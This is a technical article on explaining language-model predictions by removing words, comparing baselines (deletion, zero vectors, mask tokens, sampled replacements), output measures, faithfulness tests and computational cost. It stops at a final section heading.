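# Explaining language models by removing words: baselines, cost and nonsensical leftovers

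## What does it mean to explain a prediction by removing words?

A removal explanation accounts for a language model's output by removing one word from the input, running the model again, and recording how much the output changes. The word's score reflects the size of this change, so a word whose removal hardly matters scores near zero. Scoring every word of a film review this way ranks the words by how much the model's verdict, such as "positive", depended on them.

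Such rankings are of interest because neural networks are opaque. A network turns text into vectors of numbers and passes them through many layers, and nobody can tell from the arithmetic that the word "superb" decided the prediction. A saliency method is any procedure that scores each input word for its part in a prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of these methods, including some that use gradients and some that fit a simpler model around the one under study. Removal methods, which Sun calls perturbation-based, require the least, because the investigator only needs to run the model and read its output.

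The basic version fits in one line. A classifier reads a sequence x of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability f(y|x) for each label y. Write x∖i for the same sequence without token i. The leave-one-out score of token i is then

importance(i) = f(y|x) − f(y|x∖i).

Suppose a model gives the review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. If removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.60, "superb" scores 0.30. If removing "thin" instead raises the probability to 0.95, "thin" scores −0.05, which means that including the word made the positive label less likely.

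That line leaves two choices open. The first is what "without" means. An investigator can delete the word, which shortens the input (omission), or replace it with a stand-in such as a vector of zeros (occlusion). The second is which label to use as y. Scores for the predicted label show which words drove the prediction, while scores for the correct label show which words helped or hurt accuracy. These scores can differ considerably when the model gets a sentence wrong.

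### The output measure

Subtracting probabilities is only one way to measure the change. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are another: a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 takes the odds from 9 to 1.5, a log-odds difference of 1.79. A third option uses log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, which is small when the model is confident in the label and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The log-loss here goes from 0.105 to 0.511, a relative rise of about 3.85. All three numbers describe the same deletion, and they part ways when the starting point changes:

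| Probability before and after removal | Probability difference | Log-odds difference | Relative rise in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 3.85 |
| 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.79 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 9.48 |

The word in the last row is the least important of the three by probability difference, but the most important by either of the other measures. The words in the first two rows tie on log-odds and rank in opposite orders in the first and last columns.

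These three measures rank the words within a single sentence in the same order, because f(y|x) is the same for every word and each measure grows as the probability after removal shrinks. The rankings can differ when someone compares words from different sentences or averages a word's score over a whole test set, which is how one finds out which words a model relies on in general.

A fourth measure, the drop in a label's raw score, can change the ranking of words even within one sentence. A classifier first gives each label a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) defines occlusion both ways, by raw score and by probability. Suppose a model gives raw scores of 2.2 for positive and 0 for negative, which makes the probability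 of positive 0.90. Removing one word changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.6, and removing another changes them to 0.7 and −0.9. The second removal lowers the positive score more (by 1.5 against 1.2), but it also lowers the negative score, so the probability of positive only falls to 0.83, while the first removal lowers it to 0.60. Which word mattered more depends on whether we are measuring the evidence for one label or how that label compares with the others. Two heat maps of the same sentence can therefore differ even when they describe the same model behavior.

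### From grey squares to erased words

The idea predates its use on language. Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, explained single predictions by the contributions of the input's feature values. In computer vision, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used leave-one-out with image patches in place of words. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether an image classifier had located the object or was guessing from the surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

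Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, applied the experiment to sentences, though with a different output, a single vector that summarises the sentence. They deleted a word and scored it as one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors with and without it. For example, the score of "black" is the distance between the vectors for "the black dog is running" and "the dog is running". This score measures how far the representation moved, but not whether the word supported or counted against any label.

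The study is useful because it ran the same captions through two networks with shared word embeddings (an embedding is the vector that represents a token at a model's input). One network was trained to predict the picture that a caption describes, the other to predict the next word. In the picture network, nouns scored high, adjectives lower, and most function words close to zero. In the next-word network, the scores were spread far more evenly, with relatively more weight on prepositions and determiners. Removing "pizza" from one caption changed the best-matching image from a pizza on a plate to a table of salad-like dishes. A word's importance here depends on the model and its task as well as on the sentence.

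Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, then applied removal more generally, erasing words, hidden units inside the network, and single dimensions of the embeddings. In models that used GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings, one dimension out of fifty dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, a second dimension became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, accuracy at tagging parts of speech was 0.914, compared with 0.912 originally. A high removal score, for a word as well as a dimension, therefore shows that this particular trained model relies on it, not that the task requires it.

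### Word importance in film reviews

For words, Li and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences labelled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time: a plain RNN, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains), and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Accuracy on whole sentences was 0.453 for the RNN, 0.501 for the LSTM and 0.526 for the bidirectional LSTM. The last was a strong result for its day, though it means the network mislabelled nearly half of the sentences.

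Their measure is the relative change in log-loss on the correct label, averaged over all test examples that contain the word. The printed formula has the wrong sign. It subtracts the loss after erasure from the loss before and divides by the loss before, so "superb" in the running example would score −3.85. But the paper's tables give positive scores to important words and negative scores to words whose removal helps. Dropping the minus sign from the definition of the loss does not fix this, because the sign cancels between numerator and denominator. Reversing the subtraction does, and the published numbers then make sense. Loss cannot fall below zero, so no score can fall below −1, but scores have no upper limit. Scores in the paper's tables range from −0.93 to 104.

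That 104 belongs to "masterpiece" in the bidirectional LSTM, followed by "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). The LSTM has the same three words at the top, with "masterpiece" and "dreadful" both at 32 and "sweetest" at 14. In the plain RNN the leaders are "pathetic" (8.3), "dreadful" (6.2) and "brilliant" (5.6). Li and colleagues also give scores for some common sentiment words, of which these are five:

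| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.46 | 5.59 | 0.74 |
| worst | 7.74 | 4.70 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| love | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words than the LSTM, and the LSTM more than the plain RNN, and they suggest that the gates are the reason. The ordering mostly holds, with "hated" and "love" as exceptions. The explanation is less certain, because relative log-loss gives a larger score for the same drop in probability when the starting probability is higher. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores more than twice as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.60. For erasing "masterpiece" to score 104, the probability of the correct label would have to fall to about 0.00002 if it started at 0.90, but only to 0.35 if it started at 0.99.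 A network that is more confident in its correct predictions will therefore have larger scores even if it depends on sentiment words no more than the others do. Li and colleagues do not report how confident the three networks were, so the comparison between architectures remains unsettled.

The negative scores, which are the more original part, mark words whose removal makes the correct label more probable. Li and colleagues used them to look for the causes of errors. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which has a very positive label, "bonehead" scores −0.82 in the bidirectional LSTM, meaning that removing it reduces the loss on the correct label by 82 per cent. If the network had given that label a probability of 0.30, removing the word would raise it to about 0.80. The network apparently treated "bonehead" as an insult and missed that the surrounding phrase turns it into praise.

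Li and colleagues sort such cases into four groups:

- The word describes something in the film and carries no judgement of it, like "shame" in a review of a film that "evokes shame among all who are party to it" (−0.84).
- The context reverses the word's usual sense, as with "bonehead".
- The word stands in an unreal or ironic setting, like "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this" (−0.81).
- The word sits in a concession. "Revelatory" scores −0.90 in a negative review that begins with "flat, but" and goes on to praise one performance.

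These are good hypotheses about what goes wrong, and some of the cases recur: "skip", in a review that urges people to skip work to see the film, scores between −0.79 and −0.83 in all three networks. But the groups come from reading the top of a list, and Li and colleagues do not count how many of the errors each group covers. Some entries also fit none of the four. One "review" in the data consists of the single word "brimful" and a full stop, with a neutral label, and erasing the word scores −0.86 in the plain RNN. All that remains is a full stop, and presumably the network finds a lone full stop neutral. Whether "brimful" confused the network is anyone's guess. (The paper goes on from single words to sets, with a reinforcement-learning search for the fewest words whose removal changes the label.)

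### Methods that leave the words in place

Some alternatives to removal leave the text unchanged and use the model's internals. The simplest uses the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to a word's embedding, which measures how fast the score would change if that embedding shifted slightly. To get one number per word, researchers usually take the gradient vector's length or squared length. Neither can be negative, so these numbers don't distinguish words that support a label from words that oppose it.

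Gradient times input keeps the sign of a word's effect on the score. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the word's embedding and adds up the products. Denil and colleagues used it in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014). The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a first-order approximation for gradient scores, in which the change in the class score is roughly the derivative times the change in the input. If the whole embedding is replaced with zeros, the predicted drop in the score equals gradient times input, so the method estimates what occlusion with a zero vector would measure. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be badly off for a deep network, because the gradient can change between the original embedding and zero.

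Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score at the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its activation. For example, if a unit holds relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small losses to bias terms and to a constant that prevents division by zero, so the word scores add up to roughly the class score. Leave-one-out scores do not necessarily add up to it. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) points out that, as this constant approaches zero, standard LRP becomes the same as gradient times input in networks whose only non-linear units are ReLUs, which keep positive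 values and turn negative ones into zero. The two methods differ for recurrent networks with gates.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Several methods give different scores for the same sentence, so we need a standard for judging whether a score is right. Whether the highlighted words look sensible is the wrong standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct, and they treat pursuing plausibility for its own sake as an ethical problem.

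Poerner and colleagues give an example in which the words a classifier uses differ from those a person considers relevant. In a collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so it is a useful clue for a classifier that sorts posts by topic. Relevance propagation marked the name in one such post, but the human annotator did not. A test against human marks would penalise the method for what is probably its most informative finding in that post.

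Checking whether explanations make people better at their work doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

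By this standard, the lists of Li and colleagues prove less than they seem to. The scores are plausible because "masterpiece" and "dreadful" rank highest, as any reader would expect. Li and colleagues support their method almost entirely with results that look right in this way.

Leave-one-out has one strong claim to faithfulness, because its score is a direct measurement. The model returned 0.90 with the word and 0.60 without it, so removing the word did lower the output by 0.30. It is more doubtful that the word contributed 0.30. That conclusion requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. They report this assumption without endorsing it, and language often violates it. If a review calls the acting superb and the script brilliant, either word may be enough for a positive label, so removing each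 alone changes little and both score near zero, although together they determine the label. Sun raises a related problem in fact-checking, where a name matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and a separate score for each token cannot express the match.

The usual test of a heat map's faithfulness does not settle the question either, because it also removes words. Researchers erase the words that the explanation ranks highest and expect the model's decision to change, or erase the lowest-ranked words and expect it to stay the same. This gives an advantage to methods that score words by removing them. If removal misleads about what the model does with intact text, the test will mislead in the same direction.

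## What takes the place of a removed word?

Whether removing a word gives a misleading explanation depends largely on what the model receives in its place. A network accepts only a complete sequence of vectors, and none of them means "this word is unavailable". *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) points out that f(y|x∖i), the model's output for label y without word i, therefore has no exact value. Every removal method has to approximate it, and the approximations can give the same word very different scores.

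### Six ways to remove "superb"

Take the sentence "the acting is superb throughout" and remove its fourth word.

| Method | What the model receives | What changes besides the word |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the acting is throughout" | "throughout" moves up one place and the grammar breaks |
| Zero embedding | Five vectors, the fourth all zeros | The fourth vector may match no real token |
| Unknown-word token | "the acting is UNKNOWN throughout" | The model sees a sign for rare words in general |
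| Mask token | "the acting is MASK throughout" | The model sees a sign that it may or may not know from training |
| Edited attention mask | All five tokens, but no position can read the fourth | The sentence has a gap in the middle |
| Sampled word | "the acting is good throughout", "the acting is dreadful throughout" and so on | The new word has a meaning of its own |

Deleting a word often leaves grammatical English, as when "a superb film" becomes "a film". When it doesn't, the word's score can reflect the broken grammar. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical input negative. It labels "It's a masterpiece." positive, but deleting "masterpiece" or any other grammatically necessary word changes the label to negative. Deleting such words from a negative review would leave its label unchanged. Heat maps would therefore mark many words as important in positive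 reviews and none in negative ones, regardless of what the words meant.

Deleting a word also shifts the position of every word after it. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, typically combine each token's embedding with information about its position, so the shift changes the input for all of those later words.

Replacing a word's embedding with a zero vector keeps the other words in their positions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) recommends the zero vector as the baseline for integrated gradients, a method that removes no words but averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the real input. The paper argues that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, which makes the zero vector the extreme case of an unimportant word. This tendency doesn't guarantee that a network treats a vector that never appeared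 in training as empty. One practical advantage of the zero vector is that an investigator can shrink an embedding toward it gradually. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies embeddings by values between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.25 shortens a word's vector to a quarter of its length without changing its direction.

The label "zero" is not always accurate. The "zero erasure" in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the word with token number 0 in the tokenizer's vocabulary. This is the padding token, which fills up short sentences so that all sentences in a batch have equal length, and its embedding need not consist of zeros. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects to padding as a baseline because an untrained padding vector could happen to lie close to some words and far from others.

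The unknown-word token comes from models with a fixed word list. These models used it for every word not on the list, so it appeared in their training data. Models that split rare words into pieces seldom need one. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) replaced each removed word with the string UNKWORDS for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that generates text. A tokenizer would presumably split that string into several pieces, which would lengthen the input.

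*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measures how replacing part of the input changes tokenization in models that read DNA. In a model that groups letters into larger tokens, replacing 20 to 50 letters of a sequence with N, the symbol for an unknown base, multiplied the number of tokens by 1.28 to 1.67. The change in output therefore reflects both the lost evidence and the different tokenization of the surrounding sequence.

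The mask token comes from models such as BERT, which learned language by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* prefers it as a baseline because the model has learned in training that any word might stand there. Kim and colleagues chose not to test it because a classifier built on BERT is trained a second time, on labelled sentences, and the mask token never appears in those. Both points are true, and which matters more has to be tested.

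The case for using a mask token is weaker for models that generate text from left to right. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and claims that this removes the word's meaning without unfamiliar side effects. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes that claim only for its own model, a diffusion language model that learned to generate text by filling in masks. It notes that left-to-right models have no stand-in that they were trained to read as missing information. The second position is more convincing, since a mask token can only stand for missing information if the model has learned that meaning. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which explains the answers of reasoning models, instead uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token. Reasoning models are well trained on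 that token, but normally as the sign that a text is over.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) introduced the edited attention mask as a removal method. At each layer of a transformer, every position takes a weighted average of information from the other positions, with weights that add up to one. The method sets the weights on the removed token to zero and rescales the rest, so "throughout" can no longer receive information from "superb". According to the paper's supplement, the remaining words keep their positions, unlike in deletion, so "throughout" is still the fifth word even though the fourth can't be read.

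### Words drawn from a language model

All of these methods except deletion put something in the sentence that no writer would put there, or hide a position that the model normally reads. Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues proposed the same remedy in 2020, which is to let a language model suggest words that could have stood in the gap and to average the classifier's output over them. The score becomes

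importance(i) = f(y|x) − Σ_w p(w|x∖i) · f(y|x with w at i),

where w runs over the vocabulary and p(w|x∖i) is the language model's probability for w given the rest of the sentence. Both groups got these probabilities from BERT. It reads the sentence with a mask token in the gap, while the classifier under study only ever reads ordinary words.

Suppose the classifier gives "the acting is superb throughout" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the language model proposes four words:

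| Word in the gap | Language model's probability | Classifier's probability of positive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| superb | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| weak | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| uneven | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.68, so "superb" scores 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27. Some of the proposed words restore the meaning and others reverse it, and the average depends on the probability the language model assigns to each.

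Kim and colleagues call the method input marginalisation. They measure the change in log-odds, using base-2 logarithms, and sum over every word to which BERT gives a probability above 0.00001. In their opening example, the classifier gives the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers this to 0.890, a fall of about 2.5 in log-odds, which is large for a comma. Replacing the comma with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the average.

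They then compared the methods on film reviews from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Over 500 explanations, words that the treebank's annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with sampling and 0.175 with padding. Sampling also gave "bit" in "bit disappointing" a sensible negative score, which padding missed. The score is sensible because a likely alternative to "bit" is "very", and "bit disappointing" is milder than "very disappointing".

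The main test replaces the highest-scoring words one after another with words sampled from BERT, until a fifth of the sentence has changed, and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's probability. A smaller area means the highest-scoring words mattered more to the classifier. Across 700 sentences, the area was 0.528 for explanations that used padding, 0.517 for those that used the unknown-word token and 0.497 for those that used sampling. Sampling's advantage is consistent in direction but small.

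The scores also depend on which language model supplies the replacement words. With standard BERT, "film" and "movie" in two positive reviews scored 0.256 and 0.631, though neither word expresses an opinion. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. The classifier was the same both times, so the scores partly reflect the language model.

Harbecke and Alt call their version OLM, for occlusion and language modeling. It subtracts probabilities and draws 100 replacements per word. They explained classifiers built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" shows what the draws look like. These are some of the replacements for "forced", with the probability that the classifier then gave to the negative label:

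| Replacement | Draws out of 100 | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| cold | 3 | 1 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.00014 |

Changing the first word of the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" to another adjective can reverse the classifier's verdict. Harbecke and Alt compared seven methods, and only the two that replace words with sampled ones gave "forced" a high score. They list 43 of the 100 draws, for which the probability of the original verdict averages about 0.55. If the other 57 were similar and the intact review had a probability near 1, "forced" would score roughly 0.45, the drop in probability. Some draws produce poor English, though. The most frequent one gives "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending", and Harbecke and Alt concede that language models don't always produce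 correct or sensible text.

Their second measure, OLM-S, is the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the sampled words. It does not depend on the original word. It measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position in the sentence. The sensitivity is high for the position before "familiar" because the outputs jump between 0 and 1.

Harbecke and Alt also prove that OLM scores for one word add up to zero over all labels, because the label probabilities sum to one both before and after the replacement. No method can have both this property and the one that relevance propagation aims for, where the word scores for a label add up to the model's output for that label. If the outputs are probabilities, the relevance propagation property makes the scores over all words and labels add up to one, while the OLM property makes them add up to zero.

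Harbecke and Alt tested whether sampling changes explanations in general by correlating the scores of the words within each sentence and averaging over three test collections. In one of these, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. In another, CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Correlation of OLM with | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
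| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These figures show that the explanations differ, but not which ones are right. Harbecke and Alt admit that no general test of explanations exists.

The low figures for CoLA make sense given what each method does to a grammatical sentence like "They can sing." Deleting "They" or "sing" damages the grammar, so deletion can make most words look essential. A language model would mostly propose replacements that fit, such as "We" or "dance", so the sentence stays grammatical and every word scores near zero. In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) treats CoLA as a corner case of the method.

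### Why predictable words score near zero

The problem goes beyond grammar tasks. The sampled average includes the original word, so let p be the language model's probability for that word, and let g be the classifier's average output over all the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The average is then p·f(y|x) + (1 − p)·g, and the score simplifies to

importance(i) = (1 − p) · (f(y|x) − g).

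The second factor lies between −1 and 1, so the score's absolute value cannot exceed 1 − p. In the earlier example, p was 0.20, g was 0.61 and "superb" scored 0.27. If the preceding sentence had raised the probability of "superb", p, to 0.90, the score would have been 0.03, even though the classifier would still respond to each word in the same way.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that BERT guessed the hidden word correctly about 49, 60 and 65 per cent of the time across their three collections. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's OLM score cannot exceed 0.0003 for any classifier. Log-odds scores have no such fixed limit when the classifier is extremely confident, but Pham and colleagues found them near zero here too. They replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random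 numbers three times, and the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

Pham and colleagues consider this a theoretical flaw. They are right if the aim is to learn which words the classifier used, because it might rely on "hot" and ignore "air" and "balloons". But sampling measures how much the actual word matters beyond what its context already predicts. By that measure, a near-zero score for "hot" is correct, since anyone who reads "air balloons" can supply the word. It would be a mistake to report that score as the word's importance to the classifier.

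Pham and colleagues also found a bias in the test that favoured sampling. Kim and colleagues had scored words by replacing them with BERT's suggestions and then judged the scores by replacing words with BERT's suggestions. They had also left out plain deletion as a competitor. With deletion included, the result depends on how the test removes words (a smaller area is better, and e-SNLI is another collection of sentence pairs):

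| Test | Sampling | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, test replaces words using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, test replaces words using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method does better than the other when the test removes words the way that method does. Pham and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier on sentences without their top-scoring words, where a lower accuracy means a better explanation. When they deleted the top tenth of the words, accuracy was 74.6 per cent with deletion scores and 76.2 per cent with sampling scores, a statistically significant difference. The five other comparisons showed no significant difference. On this evidence, sampling is no better than deletion at finding the words a classifier needs.

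The likely reason is that losing one word rarely affects a classifier much. Deleting one token lowered accuracy on treebank sentences by 3.5 points, and replacing it with a sampled word lowered accuracy by 2.2. On MultiRC, which has passages of about 300 tokens, the drops were 1.1 and 0.2 points. When Pham and colleagues deleted about half of the tokens, as some explanation methods do, the drop on the treebank rose to 16.4 points. The choice of baseline matters most when an investigator removes many words at once.

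### Which replacement disturbs the model least?

Hase and colleagues compared five methods in that harder setting. They worried about out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike anything in the training data, and they give a more precise reason than most. They reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the input was strange. For one particular trained model, they argue, there is no such distinction to make, since the replacement caused the change either way.

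The main problem, they argue, is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but much of the score can come from a response to the stand-in that the model didn't learn from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative and then explains a prediction with the mask token. Each word's score is the output for that word minus the output for the mask token alone. No training example showed the classifier a lone mask token, so its output for one depends on things like the random numbers used to start training. If that output is 0.7 in one training run and 0.3 in another, a word with an output of 0.95 in both runs scores 0.25 in the first and 0.65 in the second.

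To measure how strange each kind of removal is, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of SST-2 and SNLI (sentence pairs). They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. Because they chose the tokens at random, every method loses the same amount of information on average, and any further drop in accuracy should come from the method itself.

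The edited attention mask and the mask token performed best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa on SNLI, and by up to 2.4 for BERT and 4.7 for RoBERTa on SST-2. Deletion trailed the attention mask by up to 4.7 points (RoBERTa on SST-2), and the zero vector trailed the mask token by up to 10.5 (BERT on SST-2). Sampling was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token for normally trained models. Training a model on masked inputs, covered in a later section, nearly removes the differences.

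Sampling ranked last, which is odd because it is meant to produce natural sentences. The ranking is questionable, though, because accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange a sentence is. When half of a review is removed, a language model may fill the gaps with fluent praise for a film that the reviewer hated. The classifier's prediction will then not match the review's original label, even though the new sentence is ordinary.

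The other reason is a difference in procedure, described in the supplement. For four of the methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each sentence and took a majority vote over the ten predictions, but for sampling they used only one set because it is so slow. With 80 per cent of the tokens removed, ten random sets together leave about 89 per cent of a sentence visible at least once, so the vote draws on far more of the text than a single prediction can. Some of the 10-point gap may come from this difference. It does not affect the ranking of the other four methods. The poor result for the zero vector is the most useful finding for practice, because the zero vector is still in use.

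### Is any baseline neutral?

A neutral baseline would take away the word's information and add nothing. Researchers have tried to check this in several ways, and the simplest is to feed the model nothing but the baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) does this with inputs made up entirely of mask tokens or padding tokens, where a neutral baseline should give an output near zero:

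| Input made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask token looks neutral in inputs of about 25 tokens or more, but not in shorter ones, and many film reviews are shorter. The check for neutrality also doesn't cover the usual case of one mask token among real words.

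Sridhar and colleagues use real inputs in their check, comparing how often a model predicts each label when the inputs are intact and when random parts are removed. They call the shift missingness bias and calculate it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, which is zero when they match. If a classifier calls half of all intact reviews positive but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. On medical images, medical exam questions and patient records, they found that changing the baseline did not consistently reduce the bias. For the exam questions, the alternative they tried was plain deletion.

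This measure has its own weakness, because it counts only the top label. Suppose 70 per cent of the reviews are positive and a removal method wipes out all the evidence. A classifier should then predict "positive" every time, since that is the best guess, but the formula gives it a bias of 0.36.

A clearer sign of a faulty baseline is that the answer's probability drops by the same amount whatever is removed. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, hid whole passages from models that answer questions about documents and measured how much less probable the models' answers became. When they replaced every token of a random passage with the same average embedding, the loss was 1.70 nats (natural-log units) per answer token regardless of the passage, which made each token about 5.5 times less probable. With the same number of blank tokens, the loss was 0.03 nats. The first figure therefore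 reflects the damage done by the average embedding and almost nothing about the passage. For video and audio, the two kinds of filler gave similar results, so a baseline that works for one type of input can fail for another.

None of these checks has found a baseline that is neutral everywhere, and there is reason to doubt that one exists, because "without this word" has several meanings. Deleting "not" from "the acting is not good" gives a sentence that says the opposite. Replacing it with the mask token gives a sentence with one word hidden, which might be "not" or "very". Sampling gives an average over the words reviewers tend to write in that place. Since these are different comparisons, "not" can score high in one and low in another without either score being wrong. A removal score measures a word's importance relative to a baseline, so a heat map that doesn't name its baseline is incomplete.

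Researchers can at least separate the effect of the word from the general effect of the stand-in. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models on multiple-choice questions, still uses the zero vector. But it measures the change from removing the top-ranked token, then subtracts the average change from removing 20 randomly drawn tokens in the same way. Any disturbance that the zero vector causes equally at every position cancels out, but a disturbance that is larger for some kinds of words or in some places remains in the score.

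## How many model runs does it take?

Scoring a word by removal takes at least one run of the model, and the total depends on how many different combinations of words an investigator removes. For a text of 500 tokens, about a page, the counts range from two passes through the network to a number that no computer could ever finish:

| Procedure | Model runs for 500 tokens |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
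| Leave-one-out | 501 |
| Removing every pair as well | 124,750 more |
| Deleting tokens one by one, with new leave-one-out scores at each step | about 125,000 |
| Trying every subset | 2^500, about 3 × 10^150 |

Leave-one-out needs one run on the intact text and one for each token, so a 500-token text takes 501 runs. The same text has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs of tokens and 20.7 million triples, and each would need its own run. Deleting tokens one by one and rescoring the rest each time takes about as many runs as trying every pair, because choosing the first token to delete takes 500 runs, choosing the second takes 499, and so on. Reusing the first set of scores would avoid most of these runs, but scores change as words are removed. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which "advertisement" is the most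 important word of a question at one step and the least important at the next, after one other word is removed.

Each run also takes more computation when the text is longer. For a recurrent network and a text of T words, Arras and colleagues put the computation for occlusion at T², since it takes T runs over T words each, and the computation for a gradient at 2T. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the computation for occlusion but only doubles it for a gradient.

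Sampling the replacement words multiplies the number of runs again. With ten draws per gap, leave-one-out on 500 tokens takes 5,001 runs of the classifier, plus 500 of the language model that proposes the words. Hase and colleagues used ten draws because that did slightly better in their tests than 25, 50 or 100. Even so, they found sampling more than ten times slower than the other replacement methods. Their running times suggest a larger gap, since sampling took close to 48 hours with one random removal per sentence, while each of the other methods took at most 12 hours with ten removals per sentence.

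### Words that cover for each other

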